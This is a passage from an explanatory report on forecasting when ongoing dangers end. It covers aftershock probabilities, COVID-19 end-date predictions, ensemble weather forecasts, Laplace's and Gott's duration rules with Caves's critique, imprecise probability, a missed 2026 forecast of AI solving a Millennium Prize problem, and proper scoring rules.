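If p is 1 and c is small enough to ignore, the number of aftershocks between two times depends only on the ratio of those times. K ln 10 aftershocks, or about 2.3K, occur from day 1 to day 10, and the same number occur from day 10 to day 100 and from day 100 to day 1,000. People notice the decline because each period spreads the same number of earthquakes over ten times as long. If p is 1.1, each period has about 79% as many aftershocks as the one before, but the rate still never reaches zero.

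An aftershock sequence therefore has no end date, but a forecaster can estimate when its rate will fall below a chosen level r. With p = 1, this happens after about K/r days. If K is 50 for aftershocks strong enough to feel, the rate falls below one per day after 50 days, below one per week after almost a year, and below one per month after about four years.

Aftershocks become less frequent over time, but their mix of magnitudes stays the same, according to the USGS. Large aftershocks therefore become rarer at the same pace as small ones, and some have struck months or even years after the mainshock.

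For these reasons the USGS gives no date for the end. It publishes the probability of at least one aftershock above each of several magnitudes within the next day, week, month and year. The calculation, which the USGS sets out in its description of the method, starts from the Omori–Utsu law with

K = 10^(a + b(M_main − M)),

where M_main is the magnitude of the mainshock, M is the smallest magnitude of interest, a is the productivity of the region and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more are a hundredth as common as those of magnitude 3 or more.

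Integrating the rate over the next week, for example, gives the expected number of aftershocks, N. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution with mean N, so the probability of at least one aftershock is 1 − e^(−N). If p = 1 and c is ignored, the probability of no such aftershock for a further time u, when a time s has already passed since the mainshock, is (1 + u/s)^(−K). This is the lava-dome formula from the previous section with K in place of α and no β, but here it describes how long the quiet lasts.

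The table applies the formula to an invented sequence in which K is 0.3 for aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more, which are large enough to cause damage.

| Time since the mainshock | Next day | Next week | Next 30 days | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19% | 46% | 64% | 83% |
| 30 days | 1% | 6% | 19% | 54% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% | 19% |

After a month, the chance of a damaging aftershock in the next day has fallen from 19% to 1%, but the chance of one in the next year is still above 50%. A family deciding whether to sleep indoors tonight needs the one-day figure, while a builder deciding whether to start repairs may need the one-year figure.

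Nobody knows *a* exactly. For its first forecast, the USGS takes the range of values from earlier sequences in similar regions, calculates the aftershock probabilities for each value and averages them, giving more weight to the likelier values. As aftershocks arrive, the agency uses Bayes' theorem to shift the weight towards the values that fit the current sequence. It issues the first forecast about 20 minutes after the mainshock and updates it 74 times, according to Big Island Video News' *Aftershock forecasts after large earthquakes* (2022).

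The basic version of the method assumes that the mainshock triggers every aftershock, so it can perform poorly when a large aftershock sets off its own sequence. The USGS now also uses a model in which every earthquake can trigger others. Swarms, in which many earthquakes of similar size occur without a clear mainshock, are even harder to forecast because moving fluids or slow slip on a fault may drive them. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities* describes a case in which estimates of the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within seven days ranged from 0.03% to 1%.

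About 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one. In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in Japan was considered the mainshock until a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck two days later. Aftershock forecasts allow for this by including earthquakes larger than the mainshock, but they cannot show which sequences will escalate.

Scientists can at least check these probabilities against many outcomes. The USGS issues about 5,000 aftershock forecasts a year, according to *An Interactive Web Tool to Visualize and Improve USGS Operational Aftershock Forecasts* (Paris and Michael, 2021). At about 70 forecasts per sequence, these cover only about 70 sequences, and forecasts for the same sequence tend to be right or wrong together. Even so, a year of aftershocks provides more cases than decades of long eruptions.

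### Epidemic curves

Epidemics also rise and fall, and in April 2020 a laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) used this pattern to publish predicted end dates for COVID-19 in many countries. *When Will COVID-19 End* (Luo, 2020) explains that each day the lab fitted a standard epidemic model to a country's reported cases and extended the curve to the last expected case. The lab gave three possible end dates, when 97%, 99% and 100% of the expected cases would have occurred.

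The choice of end date mattered a great deal. The run of 27 April, reported in Human Resources Online's *When will COVID-19 end in Southeast Asia* (2020), predicted that the world would reach 97% of its total cases on 29 May and its last case on 26 November. Luo acknowledged that any choice of end date was arbitrary. Some readers also mistook the percentages for probabilities. Aguja, in *Singaporean AI predicts ‘end’ of pandemic*, wrote that Singapore had a 97% chance of seeing the virus end by 9 May, but the 97% was a share of cases, and the lab had given no probability that the date was right. The model that the headline called an AI was a curve with two main parameters.

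The predicted dates also changed quickly. Singapore's last case was predicted for 15 July in the 27 April run, 10 June in the 29 April run and 28 June in the 30 April run. The 30 April run also predicted the last case for the UK on 27 August, for the United States on 20 September and for the world on 4 December (Teknoscienze, 2020). On those dates, Singapore was reporting about 200 new cases a day, the UK more than 1,000, the United States about 40,000 and the world more than half a million. In January 2021 Lawrence Wong, a Singaporean minister, said that the end of the pandemic could be four or five years away (Lai, 2021, *Covid-19 pandemic could last four or five years*).

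The lab removed some countries from its list as the data changed and advised readers to disregard its earlier predictions for them. By then, newspapers in several countries had printed the predicted dates.

The failure came mainly from the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. Each day there are βSI/N new infections and γI recoveries, so the number of infected people starts to fall when βS/(γN) drops below 1. In the model β and γ are constant, so this can happen only because S shrinks as people catch the disease. But β depends on how often people meet and how easily the virus spreads between them. In the spring of 2020, cases fell in many countries mainly because lockdowns had reduced β. The model's curve had roughly the right shape, even though a shrinking S was not the main cause of the fall.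 Most people could still catch the disease, so cases rose when people began to meet again.

Even without a new wave, the end date depends heavily on how people behave. Suppose each case leads to 0.8 new cases about five days later. A country with 1,000 new cases a day then needs about five months to get down to one a day. If people meet slightly more often and the figure rises to 0.9, it needs about eleven months. At 1.1, cases grow and there is no end date. A few weeks of noisy data are often not enough to tell these values apart.

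A close fit to past cases does not help with this problem. The Singapore lab published only curves with an R² above 0.8, so they accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the data, but R² measures only the fit to days that have already happened. Luo warned that the model suited only a single wave and that "over-optimism based on some predicted end dates is dangerous" because it might lead people to relax. Merchant (2020) pointed out a simpler warning sign in a letter to The BMJ on 2 May, *CoViD-19 may not end as predicted by the SIR model*. Cases in Italy, the UK and several other countries were falling more slowly than they had risen, so the actual end could be much later than the lab's dates.

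Other groups had similar trouble. *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic* describes a forecast for the Iranian province of Isfahan that tracked hospital cases well until mid-June 2020 but missed a much larger peak in July, which exceeded even the forecast's bad scenario. Successive fits for Singapore in *Predicting of the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Epidemic* put the final number of cases at 31,835, then 42,432, 57,639 and 58,422. The last estimate is within ten cases of the actual total at the end of 2020, but the first is little more than half of it. That total was not final, because the Delta variant caused a larger wave in Singapore in 2021. No curve fitted in 2020 could have accounted for this variant, which had not yet reached the country.

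Some forecasters stated the assumption openly. In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) made their predictions on the condition that testing and social behaviour would not change. Such a curve shows what would happen if conditions stayed the same, which can help a government decide whether to lift restrictions. It becomes a forecast only if someone also estimates how likely conditions are to stay the same.

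Another option is to forecast less far ahead. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a consortium that decided from the start to publish only short-term forecasts, because forecasts are typically accurate for only several days and there was no meaningful way to estimate the uncertainty over months. These forecasts helped hospitals prepare, but could not show when the epidemic would end.

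### Storms and heatwaves

Weather forecasters have a better way to deal with small errors that grow. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and two nearly identical starting points can lead to different weather ten days later. Forecasters therefore run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and usually with small random changes to the model. This set of possible futures is called an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts that reach 15 days ahead.

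An ensemble gives a survival function almost directly. Suppose a city counts a heatwave as over on the first of three consecutive days below 30°C. The forecaster notes the day on which this happens in each run. If the heat has ended by day 5 in 14 of 50 runs, by day 7 in 33 and by day 10 in 45, the estimated chances of an end by those days are 28%, 66% and 90%. Runs in which the heat lasts beyond the end of the forecast are censored observations, like eruptions still in progress.

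Forecasters should follow each run through time. If 40% of the runs are below 30°C on day 6, the chance that the heatwave has ended by then may be much lower than 40%, because in some runs the heat returns on day 7. The method is the same for a storm, but with a different threshold, such as the last hour of gale-force wind at a port. Storm runs differ mostly in the storm's path and speed, so the wind may end at very different times in two towns under the same storm.

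Conventional ensembles calculate the physics of the atmosphere step by step. AI ensembles learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to develop into the next, and random inputs make each run different. ECMWF put an AI ensemble into regular service in July 2025, alongside its conventional one. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with an AI ensemble and another that combines AI and conventional runs. AI runs need far less computing power, so forecasters can produce more of them. More runs give a smoother estimate of the probabilities, but they do not correct an error that all the runs share.

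A share of runs is also not necessarily a calibrated probability. Ensembles are often too narrow, especially for temperatures near the ground, so the actual weather falls outside the range of the runs more often than it should. To address this, ECMWF trained its AI ensemble with a score that penalises runs for being too similar or too spread out. Forecasters can also correct the probabilities afterwards if they know how the ensemble has performed.

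Weather forecasters usually know how accurate their probabilities are, because weather provides new cases every day. For example, they can count how often the heat ended within five days when the ensemble gave that a 30% chance. With 14 independent cases, the number of eruptions in progress in the lava-dome data, the observed share would typically differ from the true share by about 12 percentage points through chance alone. With 3,000 cases, it would differ by less than one point. Neighbouring cities share the same heatwave, so there are fewer independent cases than forecasts, but several decades of weather still supply thousands.

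Researchers can also run today's model on past dates. With an AI model they have to choose dates outside its training data, since otherwise it may do well on weather it has already learned. Google DeepMind, for example, trained its GenCast ensemble on weather up to 2018 and tested it on 2019.

These checks work best for common kinds of weather. A record-breaking heatwave has few similar cases, so forecasts that are well calibrated for ordinary summers may not be well calibrated for it. Ensembles also lose most of their skill after about two weeks, so they can help predict when a heatwave will end, but not a drought that may last for years.

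### When the signs can be trusted

An end-date forecast that jumps as new data arrive is clearly unreliable, but one that stays stable can also be wrong. Singapore's date moved five weeks earlier between two runs two days apart, while Kizimen's hardly changed after the halfway point. The date for the whole world moved by only eight days between 27 and 30 April 2020, yet it was wrong by years. A stable date may show only that every run used the same assumption.

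Forecasters who see a danger declining should ask what could interrupt the decline. A magma chamber that has stopped refilling will keep losing pressure whatever people nearby do, but fresh magma can restart the flow. A forecast does not affect a heatwave, but it can affect an epidemic, because the epidemic's decline depends partly on people's behaviour. If people stop taking precautions because they believe the end is near, the epidemic may last longer.

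The level at which a danger ends matters as much as its decline. A city can choose the temperature at which a heatwave counts as over, and the USGS can choose the magnitudes it reports, so neither has to discover the level. On La Palma, the level was a property of the volcano, and the team learned it only when the eruption stopped.

Past cases show how often such declines continue to the end. For lava flows, a forecaster can start from Bonny and Wright's finding that about 38% of eruptions followed a pattern the method could use. The Singapore lab had no comparable figure for COVID-19 because no country had yet been through the whole pandemic.

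## Estimates for dangers that have no precedent

A new kind of danger may have no past cases to forecast from and no physical signs declining toward a known end point. The forecaster still knows how long the danger has lasted, and two simple rules turn that number alone into a forecast.

### Two rules that use only the elapsed time

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, devised the older rule in the eighteenth century while working on the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose a danger has the same chance p of ending in every period, such as a day, but nobody knows p. Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. A danger survives n periods with probability (1 − p)^n, so the longer it lasts, the more plausible small values of p become. Averaging over all values of p, the probability that a danger n periods old survives m more is

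∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that the danger ends in the next period is 1/(n + 2). A danger that has lasted 60 days has a chance of 1/62, or 1.6%, of ending tomorrow.

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, published the other rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus taught that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and Gott assumed that an observer usually has no special place in time either. Let r be the share of a danger's total duration that has already passed. If the observer arrives at a random moment, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever r is no more than 1/(1 + Y), so

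P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y).

There is also a 95% chance that r lies between 1/40 and 39/40, in which case the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. A danger that is 60 days old would then last between 1.5 days and 6.4 years more.

Gott first reasoned this way in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Using the middle 50% of r, he told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

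The two rules start from different assumptions but give almost the same forecast. For the 60-day-old danger, both give about a 33% chance of an end within 30 days, 50% within 60 days and 86% within a year. They agree because both are forms of the generalised Pareto curve used for lava domes, with α = 1. For that curve, the probability of lasting a further time u after a time s is (1 + u/(β + s))^(−α). Laplace's formula sets β to one period, and Gott's sets it to 0. The hazard rate under Gott's rule is therefore 1/s, or one in 60 per day at 60 days. As with lava domes, the mean time remaining is infinite.

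Laplace's rule also depends on the choice of period. If the forecaster counts in months, the same danger is two periods old and has a 25% chance of ending in the next month, compared with 33% if the forecaster counts in days. The estimates differ because the rule gives a danger that has just begun an even chance of ending within the first period, whether that period is a day or a month. Shorter periods bring Laplace's answer closer to Gott's.

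### Caves's objections and the replies

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, read about Gott's rule in *The New Yorker* and set out to find the error in it. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) begins with cases where the right answer is obvious. By Gott's rule, a woman on her 50th birthday would have an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A 30-minute timer that has run for 20 minutes would have a two-in-three chance of running for at least ten more, although it has exactly ten left.

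The timer example shows the error in the argument. Someone who finds the timer running and cannot see how long it has run should think it equally likely to be at any point in its 30 minutes, but this no longer holds once they read the dial. Caves argues that, in general, Gott's rule holds when the age of a thing in progress is unknown, but it then predicts nothing because there is no age to multiply. Once the age is known, the forecaster should take the survival function that seemed right beforehand, discard durations shorter than the age, and rescale the rest. This gives the usual formula S(s + u)/S(s), which does not depend on the random moment of observation.

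Gott also gives a Bayesian argument for the rule. It starts with a prior proportional to 1/T for the total duration T, a standard choice for a quantity whose scale is unknown. If the moment of observation is random, the chance of seeing any particular age is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T², which leads to Gott's rule. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, replies that the prior for dangers in progress needs an extra factor of T, because a danger that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to be in progress on a random day. That factor cancels the 1/T from the random moment and leaves the original prior. Gott's rule then follows only if the original prior was already proportional to 1/T², which means that the forecaster can identify no typical time scale.

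The philosophers Monton and Kierland defend most of Gott's position in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They point out that Gott did not intend the rule for cases with good data on durations, so the birthday and the timer do not count against it. They also reply that the 1/T prior may describe things already in progress, in which case it already includes the extra factor. Bradley Monton and Sherri Roush had earlier argued in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001) that Gott's reasoning refutes itself, but in 2005 Monton added a note to that paper saying he now thought Gott was mostly right.

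Their main example is a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers. One geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. Most people would expect the second to go on for longer, and Monton and Kierland think this is reasonable even if Gott's exact numbers are not. They call such a change in expectations a "Gott-like shift" and accept that it can go the other way. People past infancy, for example, have less time left the older they are.

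The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Caves agrees that Gott's rule is the best available when nobody can identify a time scale, and Monton and Kierland agree that forecasters usually know something that should change the prior. Most dangers have some known time scale. For an epidemic, it may be the days between one infection and the next or the months that immunity lasts. For a war, it may be how long an army's ammunition lasts. A forecaster who knows the time scale and applies Gott's rule anyway ignores useful information.

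### What Gott's successes show

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports a test of the rule on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day the 1993 paper came out. Of the 312 cases decided by July 2003, 295 (94.6%) fell inside the 95% range.

This result is less impressive than it looks because, by Caves's argument, about 95% of things in progress on an ordinary day will fall inside the range whatever the pattern of their durations. If every leader served exactly four years, the rule would still succeed 95% of the time, even though a leader with three years and eleven months in office would certainly be gone within a month. The test shows that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day, but not that the rule is well calibrated for leaders who have already served a particular time. Someone asking about a danger that is 60 days old needs that kind of calibration.

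A wide range is also more likely to be right. When the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, Gott gave it a 95% chance of lasting between about three and 4,800 more years, and as Caves remarks, anyone could have written down a range like that. Gott's rule also makes a more specific claim, that something has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and Caves offered to bet against it. He collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each one, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. If Gott's rule held for those dogs, Gott could expect to win $3,000 in total.

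"I don't do bets," Gott told Physics World (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). He said the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the 24, and that the oldest six were special. He expected the 95% range to hold for at least 22 of the 24, and he was probably right. By June 2008, all six of the oldest dogs had died before reaching twice the age they were when the bet was offered. A forecaster who knows a danger's age is in the same position as someone betting on one particular dog, and cannot use the average over dogs of all ages.

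### When the moment of asking is not random

Even without any data on durations, Gott's rule fails if the danger's age influences when people ask how long it will last. Gott gives the example of a wedding guest, who should not predict one minute after the vows that the marriage will end within 39 minutes, because the couple invited the guest to see it begin.

Monton and Kierland explain why with another geyser. Suppose all geysers erupt either for an hour or for many years, and nobody knows which. A tour bus takes visitors to see an eruption start. When it is still going after a few minutes, they learn nothing about how long it will last, since they would have seen the same thing in either case. If the bus had instead happened to pass an eruption that was a few minutes old, a one-hour eruption would have been more likely, because the first few minutes are only a tiny part of an eruption that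 lasts for years. Visitors who come to see a dramatic moment, such as the geyser turning purple, can still use the rule if that moment could come at any stage of the eruption.

Gott's rule assumes that a danger is observed at a random moment in its duration, but people often ask when a danger will end soon after it starts. Reporters and residents ask about an eruption on its first day. For an eruption one day old, Gott's rule gives a 2% chance of lasting beyond seven weeks, while the Smithsonian's records give about 56%. Laplace's rule, counted in days, gives only 4%. It does not require a random moment of observation, but it assumes that half of all such dangers end on their first day, and only about a tenth of eruptions do.

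The rules are easier to defend when a danger has gone on for some time and the forecaster comes across it for reasons unrelated to its age. For example, an aid agency that reviews all the crises in progress on 1 January is not choosing them by age.

### When there are several possible reference classes

A new danger usually resembles several known ones in different ways, and the forecast depends on which one the forecaster compares it with. This is the reference-class problem. In March 2020, a forecaster could have compared COVID-19 with SARS, which health authorities contained in 2003 within about eight months; with the influenza pandemic of 1918, which lasted about two years; or with the coronaviruses that cause common colds, which have never gone away.

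The table shows how much the choice can matter for a danger 60 days old. The first row uses an invented Weibull curve with k = 2 and a median of 60 days, for a danger that is using up a limited supply. The last two rows use the curves fitted to Etna's flank eruptions since 1670 and to lava domes worldwide.

| Assumption | Median time remaining | Chance of lasting at least 60 more days |
|---|---|---|
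| Rising hazard | 25 days | 13% |
| Gott's rule | 60 days | 50% |
| Etna's flank eruptions | 93 days | 61% |
| Lava domes | 20 months | 89% |

Applying Gott's rule also involves choosing a class for the danger, although it appears not to. The rule assumes that the danger belongs to a class whose durations have no typical scale.

More information often narrows the forecast. Gott showed this with Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days in May 1993. The elapsed time alone gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents gave 72 to 4,295. Adding knowledge of how presidencies end, including the two-term limit and the chances of re-election, death and resignation, gave 226 to 2,796. Clinton left after another 2,795 days, which was within all three ranges, but only the last would have been much help to someone planning around the date.

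A forecaster without such knowledge can still combine the reference classes by weighting them. Equal weights on the four rows of the table give a 53% chance that the danger lasts at least another 60 days. Doubling the weight on lava domes raises this to 60%. The data don't determine the weights, so the result depends partly on the forecaster's judgement. People disagree about whether such a judgement should be expressed as a single number.

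### One number or a range

A danger has lasted 60 days, and a council has to house the people it has driven from their homes. The council can order houses now or wait. If it orders them and the danger ends within another 60 days, it wastes $2 million. If it waits and the danger lasts at least another 60 days, the delay costs an extra $3 million. Let p be the probability that the danger lasts at least that long. Ordering now has the lower expected loss if 2(1 − p) is less than 3p, or when p is above 40%.

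One side of the dispute argues that the council cannot avoid using a probability. If it waits, it is acting as if p were below 40%, and it should state that figure so that others can challenge it. This view goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who defined a person's probability by the bets they would accept. On this definition, a probability of 50% describes what the forecaster believes, whether that belief comes from knowledge or ignorance. Gott's rule gives 50%, so on this view the council should order the houses.

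However, a single decision shows too little to support this argument. The council's choice to wait shows only that it puts p below 40%, which could mean 35% or 5%. A long series of decisions with different costs would narrow the range, but only if the council's choices were all consistent with one probability.

The other side doubts that they would be, or should be. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because red and black in the second urn would each need a probability below 50%, and the two must add up to 100%.

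Some see this as a mistake caused by people's dislike of ambiguity. Others think the choices are sensible, and that a single number hides how much evidence is behind it. A 50% chance that a heatwave will end within a week may be based on thousands of past forecasts, while the 50% from Gott's rule is based on one number and an assumption.

Theories of imprecise probability therefore replace the single number with a range or a set of probabilities. In the statistician Peter Walley's version, the lower end of the range is the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the lowest price at which they would sell it. If the set consists of the four assumptions in the table, p lies between 13% and 89%. A forecaster with these beliefs would buy the ticket for 13 cents and sell it for 89 cents, but would refuse to trade at any price in between.

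Unlike an investor, who can refuse to trade, a council has to house people somewhere. With a range of 13% to 89%, ordering is better at the high end and waiting is better at the low end, so the council needs another rule to decide. A common rule is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. The worst expected loss is $1.75 million for ordering, when p is lowest, and about $2.7 million for waiting, when p is highest, so the council should order. The single number led to the same choice with less work. With only these two options, the worst-case rule always gives the same answer as a single probability of about 50.5%, whatever the costs.

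The range does make a difference if the council has a more flexible option. Suppose it can rent houses and return them at any time, for an extra $1.1 million however long the danger lasts. With p at 50%, ordering has an expected loss of $1 million, so a council using the single number would still order. With the range, the expected loss from ordering could be as high as $1.75 million, while renting would still cost $1.1 million, so a council using the worst-case rule would rent. A council that saw only "50%" would not know that its choice depended on p being above 45%, or that two months of a different kind of danger could easily have put p below that level.

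The ends of a range are no easier to justify than a number in the middle. The range of 13% to 89% comes from four curves that someone chose. Adding a curve for dangers that always end within 100 days would lower the bottom end to zero. Including every conceivable curve would widen the range to 0% to 100%, and no evidence could narrow it. So imprecise probability still requires someone to judge which assumptions are plausible enough to include.

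A third position is to give no forecast at all. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued against Gott that people who lack data on durations should collect some. Monton and Kierland find nothing irrational in this but think that few people could keep it up. To do so, Sober would have to be no more surprised if the ten-year-old geyser stopped in front of him than if the ten-minute-old one did. Another problem is that officials cannot always wait for the data.

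### Faithfulness and completeness

The dispute is easier to handle if the forecaster asks what a report of uncertainty is for. Parker and Risbey's *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment* gives two basic requirements for such a report. It should be faithful, meaning that it describes the uncertainty as the forecaster believes it to be, and complete, meaning that it accounts for all significant sources of uncertainty and all available evidence. The paper is mainly about climate projections, but both requirements apply equally well to end dates.

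Faithfulness rules out false precision. A forecaster who thinks that p could be anywhere between 13% and 89%, but reports 50% because the council wants a number, misreports that belief. Parker and Risbey show how this can change a decision. If a policy makes sense only when a probability is above 65%, a report of 70% appears to justify the policy, while a report of 60% to 80% does not. Their example is a set of official British climate projections from 2009, which gave probabilities for quantities as specific as the rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s.

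The requirement also rules out understating a belief. A forecaster who believes that a danger will more likely than not last another month, but says only that it might, is reporting unfaithfully. So is a forecaster who has a view but says "nobody can know".

Parker and Risbey list several forms of estimate between a full probability distribution and an admission that almost nothing is known. For a danger 60 days old, a forecaster might give a range of end dates with an exact probability or with a rough one, such as 60% to 90%. A forecaster who knows less might give a range of plausible dates without a probability, or only an order of magnitude, such as "months, not days". To choose between two forms, the forecaster should try to justify the more precise one. Someone who draws a full survival function should be able to explain its shape and why its ends lie where they do, and should use a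 less precise form if they can't. The forecaster can also imagine that the danger lasts 10% longer than the range allows. If that is easy to explain, the range is too narrow.

Completeness is harder to achieve because some sources of uncertainty are easy to leave out. The Singapore laboratory's end dates for COVID-19, for example, left out the possibility that people would start meeting again. Parker and Risbey would call this a known unknown, since everybody knew that behaviour could change. The Delta variant was closer to what they call a genuine surprise, which comes from something that the forecaster has not recognised as relevant. (Virologists knew that viruses mutate, so for them it was less of one.)

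It may seem impossible to allow for something that nobody has thought of. Parker and Risbey answer that a forecaster can still judge how likely such a thing is. They give five conditions that make genuine surprises more likely:

- the system is complex, so that small gaps in knowledge can have large effects
- the forecaster knows little about it
- the forecaster is overconfident
- it has produced genuine surprises before
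- it is operating under new conditions

At least three of these were present in April 2020. An epidemic and people's reactions to it affect each other in complicated ways, scientists had known the virus for about four months, and no government had ever tried to keep so many people at home. A forecaster could have seen all three without knowing about the Delta variant. Overconfidence is the hardest of the five for forecasters to detect in themselves, especially when their forecasts take years to test.

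A high risk of surprise should make the report less precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done this with its temperature projections. Individual modelling studies gave ranges that were meant to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The panel's experts reported ranges wider than many of these, but called them only "likely", meaning a probability above 66%. Parker and Risbey approve of the adjustment but note that the panel often did not explain which gaps it was allowing for, or why "likely" was the right level.

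Another approach is to state the chance of a big surprise separately. If a model gives a 95% interval and the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model does not apply, the forecaster can count on only a 76% chance (0.8 × 95%) that the interval contains the true value. Parker and Risbey doubt that forecasters can often justify an exact figure such as one in five, but even a rough one would show people that they should not rely on the 95%.

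### Levels of uncertainty

In 2011 the statistician David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch proposed sorting these sources of uncertainty into five levels, three inside a model and two outside it. The 2015 forecast for Soufrière Hills, the volcano on Montserrat, involves all five.

At the lowest level, the model's settings are known but the outcome still depends on chance, so the forecast gave a probability of lasting ten more years instead of an end date. The second level is uncertainty about the settings, which gave that probability a range of 65% to 84%. At the third level, the forecaster does not know which model to use, as with the competing versions that Wolpert and colleagues fitted.

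The fourth level covers faults that the forecaster knows about but has not accounted for in any of the models, such as the five years of quiet that Wolpert and colleagues warned about but left out of every version. The fifth level is the possibility that all the models are inadequate in ways nobody has recognised.

At Soufrière Hills, the fourth level seems to have mattered most, because the eruption may already have been over when the forecast was made. The 65% to 84% range did not reflect this possibility, because it covered only uncertainty about α and β. Readers who saw the range without the warning could easily have mistaken it for the total uncertainty.

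For a danger with no precedent, most of the uncertainty is at the top two levels, where calculation helps least. Gott's rule has no settings to estimate, so it has no uncertainty at the second level, but only because it assumes so much. Spiegelhalter and Riesch recommend that forecasters describe uncertainty at the upper levels in words and judge the quality of the evidence, much as medical researchers grade clinical trials. Van der Bles and colleagues, who include Spiegelhalter, suggest leaving room for "none of the above" in any list of explanations, although they admit that assigning it a probability is hard.

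### The Millennium Prize forecast

Forecasts of AI progress failed conspicuously in this way in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of them that year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library certified the proof the next day, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

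The forecast had probably failed earlier. Alexander was already citing it as a miss on 19 November, the day before the proof came out. In September, OpenAI had said that its technology was key to a breakthrough on another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

The 5% estimate was close to what the historical record implied, though the forecasters may have reasoned quite differently. Only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved in the previous 26 years (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, 2026). If an event has happened in k of n periods, the general form of Laplace's rule gives a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. That is 2/28, or 7% a year, for a solution by anybody, and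 1/28, or 3.6%, for a solution by AI, which had never produced one.

The record came almost entirely from people working without capable AI, so by the summer of 2026 it was a poor reference class for the rest of the year. Experts in the subject were also surprised. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see in his lifetime. He called the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026).

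A single miss can change how much to trust the forecasters, but it cannot show that they were badly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the forecasters were well calibrated about AI, and gave a 10% chance to the alternative that events the forecasters rated at 5% really happen half the time. The miss is ten times as likely under the alternative, so by Bayes' theorem this person's confidence in the forecasters' calibration should fall from 90% to 47%. The miss would not change the confidence of someone who had never considered the alternative.

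That calculation treats the question as if someone had picked it at random, but people talk about this forecast because it failed so dramatically. Other events that were given a 5% chance and did not happen in 2026 got no headlines. A fair test would take every question about AI that the same forecasters put at about 5% and count how many came true.

Alexander also writes that leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, although some experts do not think there is a problem. Repeated errors in the same direction are much better evidence of bias than a single error. They are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be, though, because one mistake about the speed of progress could have caused most of them.

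The forecasters could not have known in the summer which problem would be solved or how. But the conditions that Parker and Risbey list were visible: AI was changing quickly, nobody understood its limits well, and it had surprised forecasters before. A report of "about 5%, but perhaps several times that, because the past 26 years may no longer be a guide" would have been less precise but more complete, and it would have given anyone whose plans depended on the answer a reason to prepare for both outcomes.

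## Scoring end-date forecasts, and how AI systems perform

People can learn how far to trust a forecaster by scoring many past forecasts against what happened. Scoring a forecast of a yes-or-no event, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, means comparing one probability with one outcome. An end-date forecast is harder to score because it gives a probability for every day, and because the danger may not have ended when someone wants the score.

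### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Some scores that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose forecasters state the chance that a die will show a six, and each forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes the true figure, 17%, would score higher on average by saying 0%, which earns full marks on five rolls out of six.

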